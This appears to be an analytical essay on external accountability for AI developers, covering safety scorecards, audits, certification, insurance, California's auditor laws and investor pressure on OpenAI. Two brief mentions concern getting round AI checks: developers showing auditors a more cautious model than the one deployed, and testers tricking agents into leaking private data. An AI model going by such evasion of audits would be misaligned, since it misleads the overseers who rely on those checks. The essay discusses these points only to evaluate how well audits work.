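Companies improved a great deal on frameworks but hardly at all on existential safety. In July 2025 the institute asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the very capable systems it hoped to build. A year later the reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy.

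The laws can't explain all of the improvement. More than half of it came before July 2025, and the institute says that neither the United States nor Britain had passed such regulation on frontier AI at that point. A more likely cause is the 2024 Seoul summit, where all six companies promised governments they would write safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in 2025. Meta and xAI rose from an F to a D+ in this domain in the edition after that deadline.

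A weakness of this comparison is that any company can write a framework in a few months, but nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people. Companies might therefore have neglected existential safety even under strong pressure to improve. The contrast is evidence that grades alone don't produce the difficult changes, but it is weaker evidence that they had no effect on the easy ones.

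Practices that no law requires also moved in different directions. More companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. But in July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trial of whether its model helps people with biological weapons, and for not training on its users' data. By December, Anthropic's latest risk assessment had no such trial, and the company was moving to train on users' conversations by default. Its overall score still rose by 0.03, so a company watching its grade would have learned that it could drop both practices without lowering its overall score.

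Advice on lobbying also seems to have had little effect. In December 2025 the institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state AI safety laws. Seven months later it was still asking both to align their public policy positions with their safety commitments.

The grades probably contributed to some disclosures that took little effort. The best examples are Anthropic's whistleblowing policy and the survey answers. But the grades did not stop companies from dropping safety practices that had become expensive or inconvenient, which is roughly what we would expect when the rewards are modest.

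### What a proper test would need

No study appears to have isolated the effect of the index. There are no similar ungraded developers for comparison and no grades from before the first edition. The institute also publishes only twice a year, and a new law, a lawsuit and a new model can all arrive between editions.

The easiest improvement would be to regrade every edition using the evidence the institute gave reviewers, which it has published. A fixed panel could grade all of it in random order against a single list of indicators, so that changes in the panel and the list no longer affected the scores. This would show whether the companies had changed, though not why. Reviewers would still recognize most of the companies and could often guess the year, which could bias their grades.

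Testing whether grades change what developers do requires varying which developers are graded. The institute has done this to a small extent by accident, as KLD did with its environmental ratings. DeepSeek entered the index in July 2025 and Alibaba in December 2025, and neither had answered the survey or published a framework by July 2026. This is weak evidence against the index having an effect, because two Chinese companies are a poor guide to other developers, and the institute chose them for their models' capabilities rather than at random.

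An experiment could grade 20 smaller developers privately, then publish the grades of ten chosen at random. A year later, a panel that didn't know whose grades had been published would grade all 20 again. New laws would affect both groups alike, so if the published group improved more, publication would probably be the reason.

Twenty companies might be too few to detect an effect. Scores in the index have typically moved by about 0.4 points between editions. With that much random variation, the difference between two groups of ten would have to be about 0.35 points to stand out from chance, which is more than Meta's gain of 0.22 in 2026. The ungraded developers might also improve because they expect to be graded next, as KLD's unrated polluters seem to have done, which would hide part of the effect. Results for small companies also might not apply to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

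Another design could include the leading developers by varying which grades each of them sees. Grading nine companies in six domains produces 54 grades. The institute could publish a random half of them and keep the rest secret for a year. Anything that affected a whole company, such as a share sale or a change of chief executive, would affect both its published and its secret domains.

If the published domains improved by 0.3 points and the secret ones by 0.1, the 0.2-point difference might overstate the benefit of publication. A company might have moved staff from the secret domains to the published ones, and without that move the secret domains would have improved by more than 0.1. The institute could test for this by checking whether the secret domains did worse than the same domains at companies it doesn't grade.

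Keeping grades secret would deprive investors, customers and staff of information they might have used. Publishing half-empty scorecards for a year is a lot to ask of an organization that grades companies in order to put pressure on them. The organization might accept a shorter delay, or withhold only the grades for new indicators.

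## Certificates, audits and insurance

Auditors have an advantage over the makers of scorecards because they can enter a company and take their own measurements. Their weakness is that the company usually chooses and pays them. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on safety grades for AI developers, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested what happens when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor.

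### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat contains the two most polluted industrial clusters in India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an outside audit every year. An audit firm visits the plant three times, for about a day each, and measures the pollutants in its waste water and boiler gases. It then sends the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

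The rules for auditors looked strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and its reports on other plants could become void.

But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about $480 per audit on average, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so auditors could hardly have taken all the required measurements. The regulator barely used the reports because it didn't trust them.

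Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A randomly chosen half came under new rules, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
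2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

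The researchers also rechecked some of the plants audited under the old rules. The legal limit for particulate air pollution was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit for most plants, perhaps because a narrow pass drew less attention than an excellent result.

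| Outcome | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that rechecks put at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported more narrow passes than the rechecks found.

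In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore can't explain the improvement. An auditor's honesty depended heavily on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its reports.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. When accuracy began to affect pay, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped relative to what the other group reported. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an audit firm would profit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional rechecks.

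### Cleaner plants, with a regulator behind the audits

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues tested pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When they capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

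Water pollution clearly fell, while the smaller fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. That fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Those penalties are the main reason to be cautious about applying the result to AI. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth. Accurate audits gave the regulator information it could act on. A private certifier can refuse to certify an AI developer, but it can't cut off electricity to the developer's data centers.

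The new rules also didn't increase the number of plants that submitted an audit. In the first year, 70% of the plants under the new rules filed one, compared with 74% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or disputed that the rules covered them, and others risked a penalty. More trustworthy audits are therefore unlikely to persuade unwilling AI developers to be audited unless refusing becomes expensive.

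An AI version of the trial would be easiest for factual claims. If a developer commits in its safety framework to a test before every release, a second auditor can later inspect the same records as the first. A second team can also rerun a test on an unchanged model, much as the engineering colleges remeasured the same chimney.

Paying auditors according to how well they agree would be harder when they are judging danger. If one auditor fails to get a model to help with a cyberattack and a second succeeds, the first may have lied, but it may also have been less skilled or had less time. Paying for agreement could then encourage auditors to use the same familiar tests, which would make them look accurate while they all missed the same danger. Each extra team with access to an unreleased model also creates another opportunity for theft.

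Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. A developer with notice of an audit could similarly give auditors a more cautious version of its model than the one its customers or staff use. Surprise rechecks can help only if the auditor can confirm which model it is testing.

### A chemical industry code without outside checks

The American chemical industry tried to improve its conduct without auditors. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a program called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Most of the public didn't distinguish between companies, so one company's accident hurt every company's reputation.

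Every member of the association had to adopt the program, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices included steps such as reducing waste but set no numerical targets, so a company could meet the waste requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

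In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used the emissions that companies reported to the government for 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies in 1990, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly afterwards. A second analysis, which looked for changes when companies joined or left, found no significant difference. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to help than that it made members worse.

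The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. Members of the program made real progress, but they continued to improve at about their earlier pace after 1990, while companies outside it sped up. It would therefore have been misleading for the association to cite its members' progress as proof that the program worked. Similarly, better safety practices at AI developers don't by themselves prove that a voluntary pledge worked.

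King and Lenox suggest that membership can make a careless company look much like a careful one, because all members display the same commitment. Without the program, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, which would help outsiders identify the worst. Membership may also help a careless company argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice.

Some of the apparent failure could come from the data, because members may have looked dirtier than other companies by reporting their emissions more fully. Members may also have already made the easy improvements. The study covers only emissions, so it doesn't show whether members became better at preparing for emergencies, which the program also addressed.

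The nuclear power industry had more success with its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite a study by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice took its assessments of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and little price competition, whereas AI's few leading developers compete intensely.

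The chemical industry later added outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security program with third-party verification. King now says that the more successful industry programs often use third parties to check compliance. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he also says that a federal report credited his research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care improve. If so, a critical evaluation by outsiders helped improve the program in a way that years of self-assessment had not. But letting the company choose its outside auditor brings back the problem in Gujarat.

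### Certificates that AI companies can buy

Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects, as an area where companies choose and pay their own auditors. ISO/IEC 42001, a similar standard for AI, sets requirements for a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which the company handles AI. Many kinds of organization can apply, including a hospital that only uses AI and a developer that trains its own models.

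A commercial certifier checks whether the company has such a system and follows it. The company selects the certifier, pays for the work and chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A company that fails can correct the problems and try again. The main consequence of not having a certificate is losing customers who ask for one.

The certificate doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. Suppose a developer's policy requires a committee to review every model that scores above 60 on a test of whether it can help make weapons. A certifier can check that the committee exists, met and recorded its decision. A customer who sees the certificate still won't know whether 60 is a sensible threshold or whether a better test would have given the model a higher score.

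Like the Responsible Care codes, the standard mainly concerns how a company organizes its work. That matters, because many accidents happen when no one is responsible for a known problem. But a developer could deserve both a certificate and a D+ for existential safety from the Future of Life Institute.

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, created it to link certification to insurance. Auditors check the seller's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by tricking it into revealing private data. The seller pays for the assessment. If the agent fails, the seller may lose sales and find insurance harder to get.

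AIUC-1 gives businesses that buy agents more useful information than a management-system certificate does. It addresses these buyers' concerns much more than those of the makers of AI safety scorecards. An agent might handle refunds perfectly even though the developer of its underlying model has weak security or uses more dangerous models internally. A sensible buyer would treat AIUC-1 as evidence about the product and look elsewhere for evidence about the developer.

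The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of leading developers, has proposed grading audits by level of assurance. At a low level, the auditor has limited access and must take much of what the company says on trust. At the highest level, the auditor has enough access to detect whether the company is trying to deceive it. The levels would help readers distinguish a review of published documents from an inside investigation like METR's.

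A level of assurance indicates how much confidence a finding deserves, so a damning audit could have a high level and a favorable one a low level. The proposal doesn't penalize developers for either a damning audit or a low level of assurance, so its effect would depend on whether customers, insurers or governments required a particular level. Even then, they would need to know who chose the auditor, because an auditor with complete access may still be reluctant to upset its client.

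### When an insurer relies on a certificate

An insurer can lose money by trusting a misleading certificate, so it has a stronger reason than most users to check whether the certificate is reliable. In a hypothetical example, a company that sells an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year in claims and charges somewhat more to cover its expenses and profit. If certified companies cause claims half as often, the expected cost falls to $100,000. The insurer could then offer them a $60,000 discount, which would more than cover the price of a $40,000 certificate.

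First, though, the insurer has to learn that certified companies cause fewer claims. With 100 certified and 100 uncertified customers, it would expect about one claim a year from the certified group and two from the uncertified group. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 23 years of claims to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and AI agents would have changed completely by then. Early discounts will therefore have to rely on expert judgment and on data about smaller failures, which happen more often but may not predict the expensive ones.

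A discount can also make commercial sense for an insurer even if certification doesn't make companies safer. Careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate, and if so, certified companies would cause fewer claims even if the audit changed none of them. The discount would then reward companies that were already careful and might do little to make careless ones safer.

An insurer that can't price a risk can exclude it. If an ordinary business policy excludes harm from AI, a company that uses an agent must bear the loss itself, buy separate cover or ask its supplier for compensation. That may lead customers to demand better evidence of safety from developers. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to careful and careless developers, so it creates a reason to improve only if the insurer will restore cover for companies that pass an audit.

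Insurance is least useful for the largest losses, because a policy normally limits how much the insurer pays. Suppose a developer's policy covers losses up to $500 million, and the developer can take one of two safety measures. The first cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 3%. The second cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The first measure lowers the insurer's expected payout by $2 million a year and the second by only $250,000, even though the second lowers total expected losses by $500 million a year.

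| Safety measure | Expected yearly saving to society | Expected yearly saving to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer $100 million accidents | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fewer $1 trillion catastrophes | $500 million | $250,000 |

The second measure is worth 250 times as much to society as the first, but only an eighth as much to the insurer. A rational insurer would therefore offer a larger discount for the first. Removing the limit would only partly fix this, because an insurer with $20 billion of capital can't lose more than $20 billion. The second measure would then save it at most $10 million a year, a fiftieth of the measure's value to society.

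Many insurers could share the risk, and a government could cover losses above some amount. That government would have its own reason to require audits, since taxpayers would bear the largest losses.

### California's laws on AI auditors

A government can make private audits more powerful by ordering companies to have one, giving audited companies an advantage in court, or controlling who may call themselves an auditor. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that control who may use the title and, to a small extent, give audited companies an advantage in court. CIO Dive notes that companies could already hire outside testers.

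The first law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with special expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for choosing them. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them that take into account conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and false statements in audit reports.

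SB 813 expressly does not require a company to have an audit before it develops or sells an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and calls the law the first of its kind in the country. The second claim is doubtful, because Virginia had approved its own system for licensing independent verification organizations in April (LegiList's *HB 797* (2026)). Virginia's law took effect on 1 July (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026)).

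Under SB 813, an organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of bias, but the auditor still has an interest in winning the next contract. An auditor that charges $3 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years would still be paid for an honest failing report in the first year, but it might lose the remaining $12 million.

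The law also requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an organization's judgment, so the final criteria could be tougher than the payment rule suggests. They may still not be enough. Gujarat's auditors also faced limits on long relationships and could lose their certification, yet about 29% of their readings falsely reported compliance.

The second law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. It requires the agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the kinds of audit the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid interests that could reasonably impair their independence, and they can't punish employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case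 to the attorney general or another authority.

The legislature weakened the bill's rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version would have banned this for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, according to CalMatters. The shorter ban makes it easier to recruit auditors from a small pool of experts, but it also lets an auditor give a company a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

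Both laws build on duties California already places on developers. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an auditor could check promises that scorecard makers often can't.

The public might never see an audit's results. Under AB 1405, the auditor must give its report to the company it audited. SB 813 requires verification organizations to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not to publish what they found at each developer. An investor or insurer would have to ask the developer for the audit and, if the developer refused, decide what to infer from that.

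### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have created a rebuttable presumption in certain lawsuits that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model. The injured person would then have had to prove otherwise.

The enacted law makes the existence of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can mention that it had an audit, but the court decides how much that matters. The audit may not help if the developer ignored the auditor's warning about the fault that caused an accident, because the injured person's lawyers will want to use the report as evidence.

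The stronger version would probably have persuaded more developers to seek certification. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $500 million and certification would reduce this by a fifth. The $100 million saved would pay for a thorough audit and many improvements. But the developer would be willing to pay a lenient certifier almost as much as a strict one, since either certificate would bring the same protection.

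The weaker version reduces the rewards for getting certified and for finding a lenient certifier. That seems wise while nobody knows how reliable AI auditors are. If the state later finds a way to check auditors' accuracy, the case for giving audited developers more protection will be stronger.

### Scoring the schemes

Each scheme in the table gets one point for every feature it shares with the Gujarat reform and half a point for a partial version. The two Californian laws count as one scheme. The table omits graded levels of assurance because auditors could add them to any of the other schemes. It also omits Virginia's law because the law's effect will depend on how the state licenses and audits the organizations.

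| Scheme | Outsider assigns the auditor | Common fund pays a set fee | Another body rechecks the work | Accuracy affects the auditor's pay | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the second year | 4 |
| Gujarat, old rules | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Partly | No | 0.5 |
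| AIUC-1 | No | No | No | Partly | 0.5 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Partly | No | No | 0.5 |

ISO/IEC 42001 gets half a point because accreditation bodies supervise many certifiers, although they don't routinely repeat the audits. AIUC-1 gets half a point because insurers lose money if unsafe agents pass, so they have a reason to want accurate audits, although the auditors themselves don't necessarily share the loss. California gets half a point for banning fees that depend on the result.

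These scores are rough, and they measure only how well a scheme protects the auditor's honesty. A scheme could score 4 and still check the wrong things. Half a point may also overstate a scheme's protection, because the features worked together in Gujarat. For example, rechecks might change very little if they have no consequences for the auditor.

Random assignment would be the hardest feature to copy, since developers would object to admitting auditors they hadn't chosen and few auditors have the necessary skills. Rechecks would be easier to copy. If an audit cost $3 million and a second team repeated one in five at the same price, the average cost per audit would rise by $600,000. California's agency may be able to introduce rechecks without a new law. It already has to write procedures for suspending organizations whose audit reports contain false statements, and it will need a way to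 find those statements.

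## Private developers: who can press a company without listed shares

An auditor can examine a private company as easily as a listed one, but pressure through shareholder votes and share sales requires public shareholders. OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have no quoted share price that could fall after a bad grade, no public accounts, and no shareholder ballot on which the proxy adviser ISS could make recommendations.

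A private developer still depends on investors, staff and customers, who can sometimes press it harder than public shareholders could. A fund that owns 0.1% of Meta can't change the result of a shareholder vote. The Japanese investment group SoftBank negotiated its terms directly with OpenAI, and it owned about 11% of the company at the end of 2025, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

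Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed how much a large investor can obtain by contract. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three deals between 2019 and 2023. In return it got a license to sell OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 of its employees inside the company, and a say in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialized the technology. In future it may place one employee there for every ten OpenAI employees. Microsoft's staff could presumably learn far more about OpenAI's safety practices than the makers of a scorecard can. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company's responsibility was to its own shareholders and that it had negotiated the best deal it could get.

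A developer that many investors want to fund can also pressure them. Tong, Cai and Hu reported for Reuters that when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked investors not to fund five companies it saw as close competitors, including Anthropic and xAI.

Lenders can press a private developer directly if it borrows. A private company can also have a credit rating, as Anthropic did before it sold shares to the public. Lenders also finance some of the investors. SoftBank expected to borrow most of its first payment to OpenAI in 2025, and the next year it arranged a $40 billion loan, mainly to invest more in OpenAI (SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)).

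This borrowing could make it harder for the developer to raise money after an accident. SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35% even in an emergency. Suppose an investor with the same policy has holdings worth $200 billion, half of them in one AI developer, and net debt of $45 billion, or 22.5%. If an accident halves the value of the developer, the ratio rises to 30%, and the investor has much less room to borrow for the developer's next funding round. This would happen even if the investor's banks never read a safety scorecard, but they would need some information of that kind to act before the accident.

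### Listed and private polluters

Economists disagree about whether to expect private companies to behave better than listed ones. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have argued that a listed company tends to drift away from moral decisions because each of its many shareholders feels little responsibility for them. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts that private companies will behave worse, because their owners often have large stakes and so lose more profit when the company cleans up. Broccardo and colleagues favor voting by small shareholders for much the same reason.

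Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, tested this with American data for 2007 to 2016. They matched 2,345 companies to facilities regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency, though only some of these had to report greenhouse gases. About 8% of the companies with emissions data were private and independent, and about 2% belonged to private equity investors. They compared private with listed companies, adjusting for industry, state, year, size, debt and how much equipment each company owned.

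Independent private companies emitted about 33% less than comparable listed companies in the broader of two federal datasets, and 72% less in a dataset of the largest emitters. They also tended to incur fewer penalties. Companies owned by private equity investors polluted about as much as listed ones.

These results depend a lot on the adjustments. In the raw data, independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones. Among electric utilities, where Shive and Forster could measure output directly, the adjusted gap was only about a fifth, and accounting for the generators' age removed roughly half of it. Only 21 companies with emissions data switched between private and listed. They generally emitted less while private, but Shive and Forster put little weight on this because so much else changes when a company lists.

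Shive and Forster then looked for explanations, mostly by comparing listed companies with one another. Disclosure didn't seem to help, since private companies that had to file public annual reports emitted more than other private companies. It also didn't matter whether the chief executive chaired the board. The evidence that pressure for short-term profits causes pollution was mixed. Oversight looked more promising, since emissions were about 10% lower where mutual funds owned ten percentage points more of the company, and about 7% lower for each additional board member. The funds may have pressed companies to pollute less, or they may have bought cleaner ones.

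The main reason not to apply the result to AI is who owns the private companies. The most common type of private energy company in the study is the co-operative, which is owned by its customers and shares out profits according to how much energy they use, so its owners have little to gain from raising profits. Many of them are also small owners, so the finding may not contradict the theory that small owners want less pollution. OpenAI's investors want a return on billions of dollars and look more like the owners of companies in the private equity group, where Shive and Forster place Tesla before its 2010 listing. Companies in that group were no cleaner than listed companies.

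How a company pays its managers could matter as much as whether it is listed. *Production and externalities*, a working paper, finds that when managers are costly to monitor, owners rely more on performance pay, which can encourage profitable practices that harm outsiders. Shares given to staff are a form of performance pay, and private AI developers use them heavily.

### What institutional investors achieve

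Large investors can improve listed companies' conduct, at least as ESG raters measure it. *Do Institutional Investors Drive Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2018) covers 3,277 listed companies in 41 countries outside the United States from 2004 to 2013. Where institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned a larger share of a company, by one standard deviation (a typical difference), its environmental score was on average 4.5% higher and its social score 2.1% higher.

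To check whether investors caused the improvement, the study used BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which suddenly made environmental precautions look more valuable. Companies that had more institutional owners before the spill improved their environmental scores more in the following years. This makes it less likely that institutions had simply bought the better companies, although the scores draw heavily on what companies report about themselves.

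When Dyck and colleagues grouped investors by region, only European investors had an effect. In a separate test, American investors had no effect even on American companies. Pension funds, however, had an effect wherever they came from. The researchers conclude that investors bring their home countries' social norms to the companies they own. Financial motives also mattered, since investors had more influence after the financial crisis made good environmental and social scores look more profitable.

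Investors got these results mainly by talking privately to companies whose shares they already held. They rarely used shareholder proposals, and selling shares in badly rated companies didn't drive the improvement. A private developer's investors can have the same conversations without an annual meeting or a proxy adviser, so who the investors are may matter more than whether the company is listed. A developer funded by Japanese and American technology investors might hear less about safety from its owners than one partly owned by a large European pension fund, though nobody has tested this for AI.

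### Nine developers, sorted by ownership

The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison of listed and private AI developers. When evidence collection closed on 3 June, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were private, and the other four were listed or belonged to listed companies. The table averages the Future of Life Institute's published scores.

| How the developers are sorted | Average score, private | Average score, listed |
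|---|---|---|
| As they stood on 3 June 2026 | 1.28 (five companies) | 1.27 (four companies) |
| xAI moved to the listed group | 1.44 (four companies) | 1.15 (five companies) |
| xAI and Anthropic both moved, as in December 2026 | 1.03 (three companies) | 1.40 (six companies) |

The average scores of private and listed developers on 3 June are almost equal, but this is mostly a coincidence, because the gap depends on which companies are listed. With the same scores, SpaceX's listing later that month moves xAI to the listed group and puts private developers ahead by 0.29 points, and Anthropic's listing in November puts them behind by 0.37.

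The private group also contains the two highest-rated developers and the three lowest-rated, so its average describes none of them well. If the nine companies were a random sample of AI developers, their scores would be consistent, by a standard calculation, with a true difference between the groups of up to about 1.4 points in either direction, slightly more than the gap between Anthropic and Meta.

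Location further complicates the comparison. Among American or American-owned developers, the private ones averaged 1.86 on 3 June and the listed ones 1.67. Among the Chinese and French developers, the private ones averaged 0.40 and the listed ones 0.88. An analyst could use the same nine scores to argue that private ownership helps or hurts. A single company's history is more useful for understanding how private pressure works, and OpenAI's is the best documented.

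### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified that the organization had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", as Piedmont Exedra reported.

That November the board voted 4–0 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, who accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating poor conditions for developing safe AI. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds of them said they would go. Venture capitalists joined the campaign for Altman's return, according to TIME. The board reinstated him five days after dismissing him. Sutskever also voted to reinstate him because he feared the instability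 would destroy the company.

Microsoft and the staff had no vote on the board's decision, but the staff could credibly threaten to leave, and Microsoft could credibly threaten to help them. Without its staff, a company valued at more than $80 billion would have been worth very little. The staff also had money at stake. An engineer with shares worth $2 million would lose $1 million if the company's value halved, so she would have a strong reason to support whichever side could keep the company together, even if she thought the board's complaints were fair.

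This was not a simple contest between safety and profit. The board's complaints were largely about Altman's honesty, and Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from directors about their reasons, according to Courthouse News. Some of the staff who wanted Altman back may even have been trying to protect safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on it at OpenAI, said she signed the letter for his return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about the subject. (That detail comes from an account of the trial on Sarkariforms, a weak source.)

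OpenAI later gave its safety staff reasons to worry. Two independent directors left after Altman's return, and Campbell testified that their replacements didn't have the same safety experience. The company disbanded its team for controlling very capable AI shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. The directors most likely to object had already gone, though the company might have disbanded the team even if they had stayed.

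That weekend, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. They seem to have been more worried that a board could suddenly dismiss a chief executive than that it would be unable to.

Private investors sometimes fund companies with unusual safeguards. Amazon and Google had put about $6 billion into Anthropic by May 2024, even though its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, would soon have the power to elect a majority of the board. Investors may tolerate such arrangements when they know about them in advance and expect the company to remain stable.

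### Twenty billion dollars for a new structure

After Altman's return, investors reportedly balked at the non-profit's control of OpenAI, and the company began planning to end that control, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in 2024 demanded that it become a more conventional company in which they could own shares without a cap on their profits (Realtid's *OpenAI skrotar säkerheten*).

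SoftBank stated its own condition publicly. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, in two payments. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) says that the second payment would be up to $30 billion if, by the end of the year (or early 2026 in certain circumstances), OpenAI changed how it divided profits among its owners, and $10 billion otherwise. The change was therefore worth up to $20 billion in new money to OpenAI, compared with $100 million a year for the hypothetical loan discount for a good safety rating described earlier.

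OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and SoftBank completed its investment on 26 December. The new arrangement also benefited Microsoft by removing the cap on its returns and giving it rights, withheld in its original contracts, to technology that OpenAI might develop after reaching artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's managers also wanted a structure that made raising money easier, so SoftBank may have been pushing for a change they already favored. Still, the deadline gave them a strong reason to finish on time.

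The investors didn't get everything in the original plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block the restructuring, and former employees asked California's attorney general to protect the non-profit's mission, as Fortune reported. The final agreement left the non-profit in control of the company. It also required the non-profit to appoint, within a year, another director who did not sit on the company's board.

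Critics have since rated how well OpenAI kept that agreement. Their *OpenAI Report Card* finds that the company met the minimum requirements for non-profit control, but not their intent. The non-profit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, but nine of its eleven directors still sat on both boards. This kind of rating can lead to pressure without investors, because an attorney general who finds it convincing can ask OpenAI to explain itself whether or not the company is listed.

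### Have private investors asked for more safety?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a private investor making its investment conditional on stronger safety practices at a leading AI developer. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, because investment contracts are usually confidential and Dyck and colleagues found that successful pressure is mostly private even at listed companies.

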